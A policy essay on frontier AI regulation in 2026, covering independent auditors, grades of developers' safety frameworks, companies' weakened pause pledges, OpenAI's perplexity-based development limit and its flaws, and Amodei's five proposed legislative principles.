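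In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) uses credit rating agencies to show the danger of letting companies pay their own auditors. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage securities got top grades. He prefers something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, which uses independent standards to test how products fail.

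Anthropic proposed a partial remedy in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June 2026 plan for federal law, which would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping". The developer would still pay a fee, but the fee would matter less if the developer couldn't choose the evaluator.

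| Arrangement | Who picks the outsider | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no payment, but gets free access and tokens | Anthropic |
| White House Accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | The company |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | An assignment system | The developer | The government |
| Amodei's November 2026 proposal | Government agencies test models themselves or license others to do it | Not settled | The government |

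An auditor probably shouldn't have the final say over a release, because it would be an unelected private firm under enormous pressure from the developer. A better arrangement would let the auditor trigger a short automatic delay by sending a written objection to a public authority, which would then have to decide whether the release goes ahead.

### Grades for safety frameworks

Outsiders can grade what developers promise without special access. In a December 2025 study, SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

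The scores were low, from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other, but on many criteria even the best existing practice was weak. Nearly all the developers failed to set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, to say which capabilities would make them pause development, or to look systematically for unknown risks.

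A score like this depends partly on the weights. Suppose one framework gets 50% for governance and 10% for each of the other three parts, while another gets 25% for all four. If the parts count equally, the second framework wins by 25% to 20%. If governance counts for half the total, the first wins by 30% to 25%. A gap of a few points between two companies therefore means little, but 35% would be a poor score under any plausible weights.

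The study also measures documents more than behaviour. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or run careful tests without describing them. Several developers have since changed their frameworks, so the individual scores are out of date.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than frameworks. A panel of experts grades companies on subjects such as current harms, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, no company got better than a C+ overall, and none scored above a D for its plans to prevent the most extreme risks. The index is better than the SaferAI study at capturing what companies do, but its grades rely more on the panel's judgment. The institute also campaigns against superintelligence, so readers may want to check the evidence behind a harsh grade.

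Both exercises give companies a reason to improve, at least while customers and employees pay attention, but they can't make a company keep a promise once doing so hurts its business.

### Pausing while rivals continue

A developer that stops work on a dangerous model takes the loss alone, and competitors may release a similar model anyway. Companies have used this argument to justify weakening their promises.

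In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its original pledge to pause when its protections were inadequate. It now makes no promise to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

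OpenAI's 2025 framework has a narrower clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

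These reasons have some force. Suppose the chance of a disaster in the next year is 4% if a careful developer and a careless one both continue, and 5% if the careful one pauses and lets the other lead. Pausing alone then raises the risk, even though pausing together would be safer. But the careful developer may also be speeding up the race. If its presence leads the other to cut corners, the risk with both continuing might be 7%, and pausing alone would reduce it. Nobody has measured this effect well, and a company is likely to choose the estimate that lets it keep working.

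Rival clauses can also spread one company's bad decision to the others. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 5% chance a year of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, and with ten developers it rises to about 40%. If every framework allowed exceptions in that case, the whole industry's standard would depend on its least careful member. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely than a simple exemption would, but OpenAI decides whether they are met.

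Tech Trenches makes a harsher criticism of an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did too. It argues that Anthropic would never have to keep the promise because one rival would always refuse. The events of 2026 partly support this view. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work without waiting for anyone else, and remained among the leading developers. Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. These pauses show that a company can stop for weeks or a few months and keep its position, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could do so for a year.

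OpenAI wants an agreement that would reduce this burden. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Jakub Pachocki said in September he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards. OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

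### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to build models beyond a common limit until they can understand and monitor those models better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. A good model gives a high probability to the token that actually follows. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Lower values are better for both.

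Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4, or 1.04, and its perplexity is about 2.8. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives probabilities of 60%, 40%, 60% and 40% has a log-perplexity of 0.71 and a perplexity of about 2.0.

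Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures this on a fixed snapshot of its own code. The table converts some of OpenAI's published log-perplexities, assuming they use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
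| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 2.0 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which nobody can yet name |

Pachocki argues that small improvements in prediction have repeatedly brought surprising new abilities. He also thinks AI could discover much better ways of training models as soon as 2027, and that safety research would probably not keep up.

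The proposal is still an outline. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) adds that he did not define the safety milestone or say who would verify it. His one example was a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. On 30 November, OpenAI said that the criteria for passing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor the model.

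### Perplexity and dangerous capabilities

Perplexity can't replace a capability threshold, as OpenAI's own history shows. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the progress in that period came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length, which the score does not capture. OpenAI also first treated a model as High in biology during that period, and that model might not have triggered a perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score.

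By thezvi's reading, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar perplexity scores. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, before any model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. GPT-5.5 took control of a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. If models with similar perplexity can differ this much in hacking ability, a regulator can't infer a model's hacking ability from its perplexity.

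How well a model predicts OpenAI's code can also be a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Removing virology papers from a model's training data might make the model much less useful for building a biological weapon but would hardly affect its predictions of that code. A specialised biology model could be dangerous and still predict the code badly.

The score also becomes harder to interpret as it approaches its floor. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If the floor were 0.60, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.76 would close a fifth of the remaining gap, while an improvement from 0.70 to 0.66 would close two-fifths. Equal improvements in the score could therefore correspond to larger and larger gains in ability.

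Perplexity does have two advantages over developers' redline tests. Developers can measure it throughout pretraining, before a model has learned to use tools, so a limit could take effect early. It might also give warning of dangers nobody has listed, because it tracks a model's general strength. Both are good reasons to use it as an alert. A developer whose model passed an agreed score would have to stop, run the full set of capability tests, and use the results to determine whether the model had reached a redline.

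### Checking a rival's score

Microsoft has shown that two developers can compare scores. It ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, with permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison worked because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

Comparing models by log-perplexity is misleading when they use different tokenizers. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and another divides it into 200, and their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Multiplying each by its number of tokens gives 200 for both, so the models predicted the whole text equally well even though the first has a lower log-perplexity. Dividing that total by the length of the text and converting from nats to bits gives both about 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman,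 suggests reporting this figure instead.

Common units would not stop companies from cheating. A company under a limit would want its model to look worse than it is, and could submit an early checkpoint or a version trained on different data. It could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend the saved computing power on later training that the score does not measure. A verifier would need a secret test text, access to the real base model and enough of the training records to confirm that it is the real one. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to do this, and would not need to see the model's architecture.

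Even honest disclosure can face practical obstacles. thezvi called on Anthropic to publish its scores, but noted that restrictions following its stock market listing would last until 14 December and might make publication legally risky. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

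### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants legislation as well as voluntary standards. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises them as follows:

1. **Risk assessments.** Developers would have to assess an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
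2. **Testing and auditing.** Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with employee-like access.
4. **A speed limit.** Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. **Pacing.** Developers would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before making their models more advanced.

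The first two would fill the largest gaps in current law. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026), an article hostile to the plan, reports that the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, subject to a defined administrative process. This power would be much stronger than any of the audits described earlier.

Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions make it harder to dismiss the plan as an attempt to replace strict state laws with a mild federal one.

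Hot Air argues that Anthropic would benefit anyway, because the evaluators would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to the company. The concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable, and a good law would let a public body assign evaluators and exclude those with ties to any developer. But the speed limit would be an odd way to favour a leading company, because a close competitor could catch up while the leader waited 60 days to use its newest model for research.

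thezvi supports the principles but doubts that the first two have enough force. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals very little. He gives Anthropic's separate framework for California's law as an example. Tests have the same weakness if nothing follows from a bad result. The power to block a model would address this, provided that the law also said what evidence would justify using it.

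The speed limit might achieve less than Amodei hopes. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. By the same trend, a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by roughly six months.

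Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by these figures the speed limit would not be enough without the fifth principle. The figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. They also don't account for the extra time for testing, which may be the more reliable benefit of the wait.

Some politicians think Amodei should go further, and Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. A ban would avoid arguments over how long a company should wait, but Congress would still have to define which systems it covers, and would face the same difficulties companies have in writing precise redlines. Lorica raises a similar problem with proposals to pause recursive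 self-improvement, since it is unclear whether a programming agent that improves a training system would count.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, do Rosario reports, but Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development and could veto any of these bills.

### Developers who do not join

A shared limit works only if every major developer follows it. All six signatories of the White House Accord are American, so they include none of the Chinese companies that make many of the best open-weight models. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign either.

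Suppose every leading developer stops at an agreed limit, and another developer that refuses to join is eight months behind. If it continues at the same speed, it reaches the limit in eight months. The others must then let it pass them, resume work themselves or persuade their governments to intervene. A limit therefore gains about as much time as the members' lead, which AISI put at four to eight months over the best open models in late 2025. It could gain more if the outsider was relying on the leaders' published methods or learning from their models' answers, because those sources of progress would slow too.

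Governments could extend the lead through export controls on advanced chips. Amodei favours these controls, and thezvi reports that he supports three bills on the subject. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety. These aims could conflict, since China has less reason to join an agreement designed to keep it behind. An offer to relax some controls in exchange for verified limits might be more attractive, but only if inspectors could detect a secret training run.

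Within democratic countries, a law could cover every developer above a certain size, including those that would never volunteer. It would also ease the companies' worries about competition law; Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination on pace need government support. A regulator could set the limit itself and make embedded evaluation a condition of selling a frontier model in the country. A foreign developer that wanted those customers would have to accept the checks, but one that only published its weights online would not.
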